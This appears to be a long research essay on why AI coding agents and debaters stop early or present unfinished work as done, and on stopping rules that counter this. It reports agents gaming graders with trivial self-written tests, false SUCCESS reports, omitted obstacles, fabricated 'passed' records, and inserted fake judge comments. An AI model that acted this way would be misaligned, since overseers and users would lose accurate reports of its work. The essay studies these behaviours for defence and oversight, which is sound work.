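*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Fu, 2026) describes another possible cause, which Fu observed while training and evaluating large coding agents. The agents reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, then wrote a few easy tests of their own and declared the task finished as soon as these passed.

Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agents did not tamper with tests, hard-code answers or exit early. They did just enough to satisfy a grader whose standards they had guessed. According to Fu, forcing the agent through another round of work helps a lot, as do better demonstrations in training. If another round helps, the agent could have done more, so it stopped prematurely. But Fu names no models, gives no success rates and says the cause is still unclear.

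Fu also reports that the problem tends to get worse as models become more capable. The benchmarks only partly support this. In *DeployBench*, the weakest model wrote the most false SUCCESS reports, 17, but the strongest still wrote 12. When the three strongest models stopped and their work had failed, they always reported SUCCESS, whereas the two weakest often reported that the work was incomplete. In *CodeActionBench*, however, the most successful system made false claims in a smaller share of its failed attempts than either Claude Opus 5 system.

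Fu relies on *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, for the underlying mechanism. In it, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as forming a picture of the grader and acting on what the model believes the grader rewards. A model can do this without cheating, and it can also cheat out of habit without thinking about a grader.

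To measure reward-seeking, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a repeated operation in Python, while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The measure, called the grader gap, is

(share of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (share when the other authority wants them).

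If the two copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their answers, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that followed the other authority.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap grew as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. To check the method, they also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

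They then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had earlier. Fu overstates this result by calling it an erosion of honesty, because the late model was more responsive to the grader in both directions and could also become more honest if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

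Fu's other main source is OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). Fu cites its finding that the rate at which o3 mentioned being in an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% as training progressed. That increase occurred on alignment tests, while the rate stayed at zero on capability tests, which are closer to ordinary coding work.

A broader measure in the same research supports Fu better. It counts any reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that lies outside the scenario the model was given, and it rose on both kinds of test. One of the alignment tests gives the agent an impossible programming task to see whether it will falsely claim to have finished. The model reasoned this way in 62.1% of that test's samples late in training and 58.3% after release, though these figures don't measure how often it made false claims. Such reasoning is very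 rare in real use, or at least rarely written down. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic.

The evidence from Anthropic is less direct. Fu borrows the term "agentic laziness" from the model card for Claude Haiku 4.5, where it describes, but does not explain, stopping too soon, giving incomplete answers and cutting corners. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They also report that Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this sometimes affected its behaviour.

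These studies make Fu's explanation plausible, but none measured when an agent stops. Højmark and colleagues' method could test it directly. Documents would teach one copy of a model that graders run a few quick tests while users want exhaustive checking, and teach another copy the reverse. If the first copy stopped sooner on the same tasks, the model's beliefs about its grader would be affecting when it stopped.

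### Reward for looking finished

An agent could also learn to stop early without any concept of a grader. If training accepts weak evidence of completion, it rewards attempts that stop at the first passing test, which strengthens the habit. The agent that tested only an empty list shows that training can produce something close to this, although its reward came from passing a check it had written rather than from a judge's decision to end the work.

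Goal commands add a judge that could, in principle, make such training better or worse. A judge that accepted a polished summary would reinforce the habit of stopping early and end the episode as well, while one that rejected weak evidence would not reward the habit. The benchmarks don't show which would happen, because they tested models that were already trained and didn't use a judge. A fair comparison would train one copy of an agent with a strict judge and another with a lenient judge, then check whether the second copy stopped on unfinished work more often.

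The quality of an agent's reports matters in either case, and newer models can be worse at reporting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so the models can often report an obstacle when told to.

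This kind of omission can make an early stop harder to detect, though it isn't an early stop itself. If a missing file prevents an agent from running half of the tests and the agent reports this, a judge would answer "not yet met" or perhaps "impossible". If the agent doesn't report it, Claude Code's evaluator might still find the failed command in the conversation, but a user who reads only the final message wouldn't know that anything was missing.

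## Does debate with a judge-controlled ending reward premature closure?

An agent that passes off unfinished work as complete usually has nobody to contradict it, but in a debate its opponent gains if the judge listens long enough to hear the objection. The human debates that Michael and colleagues ran show how judges used their power to end a session, and we can work out from the scoring rules what each debater stood to gain from an early stop.

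### Debating a story the judge has not read

The debaters argued about the plots of old science fiction stories. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and each debater had to defend one. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. A speech could run to 750 characters, including 250 of quotation. Both debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's. The judge then commented, debater A replied, then debater B, and this repeated until the judge ended the session. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team.

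The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This score and the debaters' (log₂ of the final probability on their own answer) counted toward leaderboards. The judges' hourly pay did not depend on it.

Without the 0.05 per-round penalty, a judge could have continued the debate until the debaters had quoted the whole story. Michael and colleagues kept the penalty small so that judges would not hurry. A well-calibrated judge has an expected score of −0.47 when 90% sure and −0.40 when 92% sure, so even that small increase in confidence improves the score by 0.07, more than the penalty for another round.

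They gave the debaters no such penalty, because a debater who expected to lose might then try to lose faster. Suppose a debater expects the judge to end up at 10% on their answer, for a score of −3.32 regardless of how many rounds the debate lasts. With a penalty of 0.05 per round, losing after one round instead of five would raise the debater's total score by 0.2, which would be a reason to argue badly and end the debate sooner.

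The table compares debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The judge chose when to end the session in both formats. GPT-4, a 2023 model, replaced the experts in some sessions.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
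| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The gap between 84% and 74% is statistically significant (p = 0.04), while the two GPT-4 settings did not differ detectably. Human debates were the shortest sessions and the most accurate, so a short session is not by itself a sign of premature closure. A judge who answered 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the average in every setting except human debate. Under this scoring rule, then, many judges of consultancies used extra rounds that did not improve their scores enough to offset the penalty.

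### Judges who stopped too soon

Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of every wrong verdict in their human sessions. In 25% of the wrong debates, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching to the other answer, before anyone could reply to the new reasoning. The percentages in their table imply about 24 wrong debates, so these are roughly six cases and two cases. Of about 25 wrong consultancies, roughly two ended after a single round and roughly one ended immediately after the judge switched answers.

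Stopping after one round is especially risky in this format because the debaters write their openings at the same time, so neither has answered the other. Stopping after a later round is less risky, but it still leaves debater B's latest claims unanswered, since B always speaks last before the judge decides.

Other faults were more common than stopping early. In about eleven of the wrong debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story, and in about nine the judge missed a clear argument. A debate could be tagged with several faults, so some of the early stops may have done no harm by themselves.

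The tags also lack a comparison group, because Michael and colleagues applied them only to wrong verdicts. Six wrong verdicts after one round would be an error rate of 15%, about the same as for all debates, if 40 of the 154 debates ended that early, but 50% if only 12 did. Which is closer to the truth can't be determined from the published averages.

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped early, even though the penalty was small, because reading and judging another round took time and effort that the score did not include. This explanation does not depend on anything the debaters did. The list of error types has no entry for a debater who pressed the judge to finish, so the eight cases are evidence of premature closure but not that debaters caused it.

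### Who gains from an early stop

In one of the published debates, the question is why a Russian spy, Pashkov, sells small arms to Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. After the openings, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer, partly because the judge had overlooked the honest debater's mention of the arms. The honest debater protested, and the judge moved to 60% on the correct answer. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge ended the debate at 99%.

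If the judge had stopped after the openings, the debater with the wrong answer would have scored −0.51 instead of −6.64, and the honest debater −1.74 instead of −0.01. Michael and colleagues picked this transcript because debate worked well in it, and the timing of the ending will affect scores less in most debates. For a milder case, suppose the judge's credence in the wrong answer is 0.7 now and would fall to 0.3 if the debate went on. Stopping now would raise the score of the debater defending that answer by log₂(0.7/0.3) = 1.22 bits, where one bit is a doubling of the judge's credence. By the general formula for an ending's value, raising the chance of a stop by 30 percentage points would add about 0.37 bits to that debater's expected score.

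The direction of these stakes is no accident of the examples. Suppose the judge updates correctly by Bayes' rule and currently has credence p in the true answer. Let T(e) be the probability that the next round produces evidence e if that answer is true, and F(e) the probability if it is false. The judge expects e with probability M(e) = pT(e) + (1 − p)F(e), and on seeing it multiplies the credence in the true answer by T(e)/M(e). Because the answer is in fact true, evidence turns up with the probabilities T(e). The honest debater's score therefore changes on average by

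Σ T(e) log₂[T(e)/M(e)] = D(T‖M),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. The other debater, the liar for short, sees an average change of

Σ T(e) log₂[F(e)/M(e)] = D(T‖M) − D(T‖F).

This is never positive, because M is a blend of T and F and is therefore at least as close to T as F is. On average, another round helps the honest debater and hurts the liar.

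To put numbers on it, suppose the next round will point to the correct answer 80% of the time, and the judge knows this.

| Judge's credence in the truth | Honest debater's average gain from another round | Liar's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.53 bits | 0.67 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.28 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.11 bits | 1.09 bits |

In every row, including the last, where the liar is behind, the liar does better if the judge stops now. This is because the logarithm heavily penalizes a fall to very low credence, so a losing debater has little to gain from a gamble.

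Under win-or-lose scoring, a debater's incentive to stop depends on whether they are ahead. Suppose a debater scores 1 if the judge ends above 50% on their answer and 0 otherwise. If the judge is at 70% on the true answer, the honest debater is certain to win if the debate stops and has an 80% chance of winning after another round, so they want to stop. The liar wants to continue because another round raises their chance of winning from zero to 20%. Replacing the logarithmic score with a simple verdict would therefore give honest debaters an incentive to end the debate prematurely whenever they were ahead.

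A debater can also risk a bolder lie when the debate is more likely to stop before the opponent replies. Suppose a cautious argument leaves the judge 50% confident in the liar's answer, for a score of −1. A bold lie raises that confidence to 80% if the debate ends before the opponent replies, but lowers it to 10% if the opponent exposes the lie. The scores are −0.32 and −3.32, so the lie improves the liar's expected score only if the chance of a stop before the reply is above about 77%. Michael and colleagues make a similar argument about debates without a fixed length, in which the threat of another round discourages lies. They give this as one reason their debates helped judges when earlier one- and two-turn debates on similar questions had not, though judges in the earlier experiments could also skim the text and could not question the debaters.

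These are averages over what might happen in the next round, and a debater often has a better idea of what will happen. A liar who sees that the honest side has already used its best quotation may want to continue. Both debaters see the judge's probabilities every round, so they can also tell when stopping would benefit them.

Honest debaters sometimes stop even when it is in their interest to continue. In a pilot version of the experiment, the judge stayed silent and the debate continued until both debaters agreed to end it. These debates often ended too early because the honest debater, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing their case already was to the judge, who didn't.

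### Judges who tire, overreact or get lost

The derivation assumes a judge who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. Real judges fail to do this in several ways, some of which reverse the liar's preference.

A tired judge gives the liar a reason to prolong the debate only if the judge has nearly stopped reading. With ordinary tiredness, the liar still does better by stopping early. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to the wrong answer, which the liar is defending. In the next round, the liar makes a new claim and the honest debater answers it. The judge's probability falls to 0.3 if the judge takes in the answer and rises to 0.8 if the judge misses it. Continuing then benefits the liar only if the judge would miss the answer more than 80% of the time.

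An overconfident judge can make both debaters want the debate to stop. Suppose the judge starts at 50% and the next round favors the correct answer 80% of the time, but the judge treats it as 99% reliable. The judge then ends up 99% confident in the honest debater 80% of the time and 1% confident otherwise. This gives the honest debater an average score of −1.34, which is worse than the −1 from stopping at once. The liar's average falls to −5.32. Judges in the human debates were also overconfident, but less so. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

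Some judges may become less accurate as a debate goes on. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a little-known scientific or technical development. Every debate had three speeches per side. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single consultant, which is no real change. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). If a judge really does get less accurate with each round, a dishonest debater benefits from prolonging the debate.

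Michael and colleagues report that Barnes and Christiano, in debates about physics puzzles, encountered dishonest arguments with so many parts that the honest side knew the conclusion was false but could not say which step had failed. This was not a significant problem in Michael and colleagues' own debates, they found, where quotations from the story constrained the arguments. If long arguments confuse the judge, a dishonest debater has reason to delay the verdict rather than hasten it. Anyone checking whether debaters in a new system influence when the judge ends the debate should therefore look for delay as well as early closure.

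Consultancy differs because no opponent supplies the missing evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. More rounds would have helped only if the judge had asked better questions. A judge who correctly allowed for the consultant's selective quoting would still, on average, learn something from each round, and the derivation would hold. But dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, which suggests that judges often did not allow for it correctly.

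### Listeners who can walk away

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a speaker with a fixed goal tries to persuade a listener who may stop listening. The running example in *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) is a salesperson who wants a sale whether or not the product suits the customer. The evidence is public and the salesperson can't fake it, but it takes time to produce, and both sides bear a cost while it arrives. At every moment the customer can buy, leave or keep listening.

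Suppose the customer thinks there is a 30% chance that the product suits him and would buy at 50%. The salesperson can choose evidence that either rules the product out or raises the customer's belief to some target at which he buys. If the customer updates correctly, his belief must average 30% over the possible outcomes, so a target of 50% produces a sale with probability 0.3/0.5 = 60%, and half of those sales are mistakes.

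| Belief at which the customer buys | Customers who buy | Customers who buy by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 75% | 40% | 10% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% |

The salesperson would like the customer to settle at 50%, which is a kind of premature closure. But at 50% the customer is indifferent between buying and leaving, so he has spent time listening and gained nothing. If he expects only that much evidence, he does better not to listen at all. Che and colleagues prove that this breakdown is always a possible equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. The customer decides at once because he expects too little evidence to justify listening. The salesperson, with only an instant left, tries for the quickest result that would tip the decision, and the customer has no reason to wait for that kind of evidence.

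In better equilibria, the customer expects evidence up to a higher target, such as 75%, and waits for it. If the salesperson pauses at 50% in the hope of a sale, the customer keeps waiting because he takes the pause for a temporary lapse, so the salesperson gains nothing by stopping short. Che and colleagues show that when the cost of listening is small enough, every target from just above 50% to nearly 100% can be sustained in this way. The salesperson wants an early decision in all of these cases, whether or not the customer will make one.

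In oversight, this means that a judge known to wait for strong evidence removes much of the reward for pushing, even without a fixed rule about length. A judge known to be impatient also changes which arguments debaters make. In the model, a salesperson about to lose the customer tries a long shot, such as praising a feature that few customers need. This can succeed quickly, but it usually fails and lowers the customer's confidence.

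Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, ask a related question about drug regulation: who should decide when the research is finished? A company pays for trials and wants approval in any case, while the regulator wants to approve only good drugs. They compare three arrangements:

- The company stops when it likes and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it application. It applies as soon as the evidence would barely persuade the regulator.
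- The regulator can always ask for more research. It demands stronger evidence, since it doesn't pay for the trials, and the company gives up sooner on drugs that look weak.
- The regulator commits to a standard in advance. Its best choice is more lenient than what it would demand case by case, because the company then keeps testing for longer.

A stricter judge can replace one form of premature closure with another. The company submits fewer applications with barely enough evidence, but it abandons more of its research before anyone knows whether the drug works. Henry and Ottaviani find that when trials are expensive enough, society does better by leaving the decision to the company.

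The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment could not abandon the argument and faced no penalty for extra rounds, so a demanding judge did not risk driving them away. A penalty per round would have brought that risk back, which is another reason to leave it out. Both economic models have only one speaker, which makes them closer to consultancy than to debate. The speaker also starts with the same beliefs as the listener, whereas a debater knows which answer is true. In debate too, though, the speaker's behaviour depends on the listener's expected stopping rule. Neither model addresses whether training would lead a policy to one of these equilibria.

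### How much another round adds

Whether stopping early does harm depends on what the missing rounds would have added. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured this directly with language models in every role. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared full debates, which had a further round of speeches, with an openings-only version in which the judge decided without that round.

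Debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally. In those pairings, the openings alone did as well as the full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict either way in 94 to 99% of cases. In the other two pairings, neither version helped. The critic there was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it.

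The first round in Elasky and colleagues' setup differs from the first round in the human debates, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that one-round human debates went wrong. The critic has already seen the proposer's solution, so its opening is a reply, whereas the human debaters wrote their openings blind. The model judge could also see the whole problem and check the work, while the human judge depended on the debaters for all of the story's text. Stopping after one round is far more dangerous when neither debater has answered the other and the judge can't look for the answer alone.

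A weak judge may need a rebuttal even after hearing a critique. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a smaller model as the judge. They compared a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal. The rebuttal did not help with the ordinary judge. It did help when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The trained model then came close to the accuracy it had reached with the ordinary judge and a critique.

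Returns also diminish in discussions without a judge. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed 50 graduate-level science questions and settled each by majority. Most of the improvement came between the first and fourth rounds, so stopping after round one would have lost most of it, but further rounds added little. Across these settings, therefore, no single number of rounds determines whether a stop is too early.

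### What trained debaters have learned

All of this establishes an incentive to finish early under stated assumptions. Testing whether debaters learn to do so would require training them with a judge who can end the debate, and no published study appears to have done this. The closest work trains either a debater or a stopping rule, but not a debater that learns from a judge's decisions to stop.

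Training changes how models debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had practised against themselves. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. The number of turns was fixed, so neither role could gain by changing when the debate ended.

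Debate kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer than training without a critic, and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But it required a limit on the critic's words. In early trials without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The trained critic exploited length by using more words per turn rather than more turns, but this still makes the worry that a judge will get lost in long arguments more than theoretical.

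Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments into its solutions written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. With the weakened judge, one such comment read "The judge is convinced". The judge could not stop early, so these comments could only affect the verdict. If the judge could stop once convinced, the same comments might also end the episode sooner, and the reward for the verdict would reinforce them without any separate reward for speed. Kenton and colleagues did not see this habit late in training when a critic was present and the judge was not weakened.

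*Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a moderator model that decides after each round whether a discussion between several models should continue, up to five rounds. Before training, the moderator often used nearly all five. Training rewarded it for good outcomes, and it learned to stop much sooner, especially on easier questions. Accuracy was higher than with common ways of settling such discussions. The moderator learned separately from the debaters, so they had no chance to adapt to its stopping rule.

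A direct test would join the halves by training two sets of debaters against the same judge, one in debates that end when the judge chooses and the other in debates whose length is drawn at random in advance. If the derivation correctly predicts what debaters learn, the first set should learn to get earlier stops when defending the false answer than when defending the true one, and the second set should not. Under win-or-lose scoring, the difference in stopping times should instead depend on which debater is ahead. The human transcripts could give a first indication, since they record the judge's probabilities at every turn and which side was lying. But people competing for a place on a leaderboard bring habits from elsewhere, so early stops in those transcripts could not show that the scoring rule had taught debaters to seek them.

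## Which stopping rules weaken the push for premature closure?

An agent that raises the chance of a stop, h, by Δh gains γΔh(E − V), where E is the value of ending and V is the value of continuing. A designer can therefore make h harder for the agent to change, lower the value of ending with unfinished work, or raise the value the agent expects from continuing. Learning a reward for the absorbing state and bootstrapping past a cut-off both correct the value that the algorithm assigns to an ending, but neither helps when a judge mistakes partial work for a finished job.

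### Limiting the agent's influence on the stop

If the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance, Δh is zero whatever the agent does. The agent can still try to win a better verdict but can't get it sooner. However, easy and hard tasks then get the same number of rounds. An agent that knows the limit may also plan for the last moment, as the hopping robot did when it threw itself forward. Drawing the length at random prevents that, though some episodes will then be too short for the task.

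*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compares fixed numbers of rounds with a rule based on how much the draft changes. One model drafts an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises. After each round, a program converts the draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance from the previous draft. The loop stops when two distances in a row are below 0.06. In one run the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft. The table covers 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and six rounds gave an average of 0.670.

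| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Drafts stop changing, or a judge sees no improvement | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best round, chosen in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The change-based stopping rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a fixed limit of three rounds saved more. The answers were short, so there was little to revise. Asking a judge after every round made the loop stop sooner but more than doubled its token use, because the judging used more tokens than the shorter loop saved.

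The rule has a serious weakness as a defence against premature closure, because a writer can end the loop by repeating its last draft twice. Each repeat produces a distance of zero. Shrivastava did not train the models under this rule, so they had no opportunity to learn to do this, but a policy that lost reward with every round could learn it.

With a compulsory extra round, the judge still decides when to stop, but the decision takes effect one round later. In the earlier example, the debater's wrong answer stands at 70% and would fall to 30% after the opponent's reply. The debater scores −0.51 if the debate stops immediately and −1.74 if it continues. If the opponent always gets one reply after the judge calls for a stop, the debater scores −1.74 either way and gains nothing from the early call. The rule would also have prevented the verdicts that some human judges gave after a single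 round.

A compulsory extra round works only if it brings out the damaging evidence. A coding agent that fills the round with another summary of its own work tells the judge little. If exposing an error takes two replies, one compulsory reply removes only part of the gain from finishing early.

### Stops that require checkable evidence

An overseer can also refuse to end an episode until a program has checked the evidence. A flattering account of the work then does nothing to h. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built a system of this kind for agents that answer questions by calling tools. It works in five steps:

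1. Before the run, the designer writes a contract that the agent cannot change. It lists the required answers, the items and dates they must cover, and the permitted calculations.
2. As the agent works, the system records each tool call as a receipt, which shows where a value came from, whether the call succeeded, and which item and date it concerns.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate. For each answer, it gives the value, the receipts behind it and the calculation that connects them.
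4. A fixed program checks that the certificate matches this task and this record, that no required answer is missing, and that every cited receipt exists, succeeded and has the right scope. It then repeats the calculation.
5. If everything agrees, the run ends. Otherwise the agent receives codes for the failed checks and continues.

Suppose the task is to find three shops' total sales for March. The agent certifies 120 and cites receipts for 30, 40 and 50. The program adds them up and accepts. It would refuse if the agent had left out a shop, cited April's figure for one of them or certified 130.

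Liu's benchmark has 48 synthetic tasks of six types, such as looking up a value, ranking items or comparing two dates. Each task has one sound version and eight faulty ones. On the 36 tasks reserved for the final test, the program accepted every sound version and none of the 288 faulty ones. An existing termination critic accepted 252 of the faulty versions, but this comparison is weak evidence because shortcut rules settled all of the critic's decisions without calling a model, and because Liu designed the faults around the same requirements that the program checks. A language model that read the full record accepted only 56 faulty versions, but it also rejected 18 of the 36 sound ones.

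In a second experiment, the agents could act on a refusal. Liu started each of 24 new tasks from two points, one where the evidence was complete and one where some was missing but obtainable. Gemini 2.5 Flash planned the agents' actions. The table covers the 22 tasks in the main analysis, with three runs from each starting point.

| What decides | Unfinished runs ended without support (of 66) | Finished runs sent back (of 66) | Runs completed with support (of 132) | Average turns |
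|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 47 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| Critic, with one attempt at recovery | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Certificate check | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The certificate check eliminated the unsupported endings without sending back any finished work. It took 0.9 more turns and about 4,650 more tokens per run than the critic that allowed one recovery. But it did not make the agent much more capable, and 35 of the 132 runs still failed to reach a supported completion within their budget.

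The guarantee depends on the contract and the record. If the contract omits a requirement, the agent can ignore it and still finish. The program can recompute a sum or a ranking, but it can't check in the same way whether an essay is thorough. Deng (2026) proves a related theorem for Autopilot, a system that forbids an agent to report "done" unless a check has run and passed. Under the theorem, an agent that finishes has achieved the goal if the checks are sound, the system enforces the rule, and the plan covers the whole goal. An agent trained against such a system would have a reason to search for whatever the plan left out. Liu's experiments used already-trained agents, so they don't show how well the certificate would withstand that search.

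The evidence must also come from a source the agent cannot write to. *Nidus* (2026), which describes a system for AI-assisted engineering, reports that an agent submitted records marked "passed" for features it had never tested. The developers responded by having the server compute a fingerprint of the test files, so the agent no longer supplied this part of the evidence.

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to coding. Its system treats "tested", "reviewed" and "done" as claims, and acts on them only if fresh evidence tied to the current version of the code passes a mechanical check. "Proof" here means evidence that the check accepts, not proof that the program is correct. An experiment with 9,240 cases measured how often a loop amplified planted faults that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 cases with an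 ordinary loop, 14 with an added reviewer, and 2 when the loop could not advance without passing review.

The difference between 14 and 2 suggests that a reviewer helps much more when the agent cannot proceed past an objection. A compulsory extra round likewise achieves little if the agent can ignore its results. But the gain was small in absolute terms, because the ordinary loop failed in only 1.7% of cases. The experiment also covered just 24 tasks and one family of models.

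### When the evidence never passes

Strict evidence rules can stop good work from counting as finished. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 minutes for each of 20 real software problems. An ordinary agent solved 14 of 20, and an agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of the 19 that could be scored. An agent under LoopSkill's full set of evidence checks solved 7 of 19, and none of those 19 runs reached formal completion.

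Seven correct repairs therefore never counted as finished. In eight runs, the agent's report did not match the required format or the recorded code change, and in six the problem was in setting up the run or passing identifiers between programs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that software should fill in such details instead of leaving them to the model. They stopped the experiment early after seeing initial results, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, if a developer had given the training reward only for formal completion, all of these runs would have received zero, and the agent would have had nothing to learn from.

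A rule that stops the agent from finishing early also needs a way out for tasks the agent can't complete. *Push Your Agent* (2026) describes a controller that blocks the agent from finishing until it has submitted a set number of verified items. If the target is ten and only eight exist, the agent has to continue until its budget runs out. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) lets the agent decline after a limited number of rejections and report which check it failed. In a very small pilot study, agents without checks answered none of ten questions and ran until they hit a limit. With checks, the best version answered eight and declined two. Declining needs its own check in training, because an agent that can decline freely may give up on tasks it could have solved.

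### Paying on a later audit

A judge who approves partial work makes the value of ending the episode with it too high. An audit can lower that value without changing when the episode ends. In the earlier approval example, the judge approves the summary of partial work 75% of the time. If the agent can resubmit after a rejection and turns carry no penalty, submitting the summary first and doing the full work only if it is rejected is worth 0.975, compared with 0.9 for doing the full work from the start.

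If auditors later check a share *a* of all approved submissions and withdraw the reward of 1 from any that are incomplete, the summary strategy loses 0.75*a* on average. Doing the full work becomes the better choice once that loss exceeds the summary strategy's advantage of 0.075, which happens when *a* is above 10%. With a penalty of 0.05 per turn, the advantage is 0.225 and the auditors have to check 30%. A fine of 1 on top of the lost reward would halve both shares. If the auditors notice only half of the incomplete submissions they check, both shares double.

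These figures assume that the auditors never fault finished work and do not share the judge's blind spots. An auditor who reads the same summary as the judge will probably make the same mistake, so auditors need independent evidence, such as tests the agent has never seen. Audits also take staff time, and training has to wait for the results or use provisional rewards.

### Approval for each step

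An agent that earns its reward from a later audit has an incentive to shape what the audit will find. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method from Google DeepMind that removes credit for later outcomes altogether. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus everything that follows. MONA credits it with

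r + A,

where A is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

In the test-writing experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and a language model scored them from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The model then wrote a program and received a reward from 0 to 1 based on the share of those tests the program passed. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards.

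The ordinary agents learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as the one with the empty list, followed by programs that did little more than pass them. They earned more reward than the MONA agents but did worse on held-out, high-quality tests. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both score 1 for correctness, and the program then passes all of the trivial tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the trivial tests by 2 to 1.7. MONA counts only the correctness score when it trains the first step, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests either easier or more thorough. If trivial tests were more often correct, MONA would favour them too.

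MONA therefore moves much of the incentive into the approval signal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for its current step, but none to influence those for later steps. Such an agent has no reason to choose an easy test now so that a judge will stop the work five turns later. It can still gain from a final message that persuades the overseer the job is done, because the message is rewarded in the same step. MONA helps with premature closure to the extent that overseers judge single steps better than long strategies.

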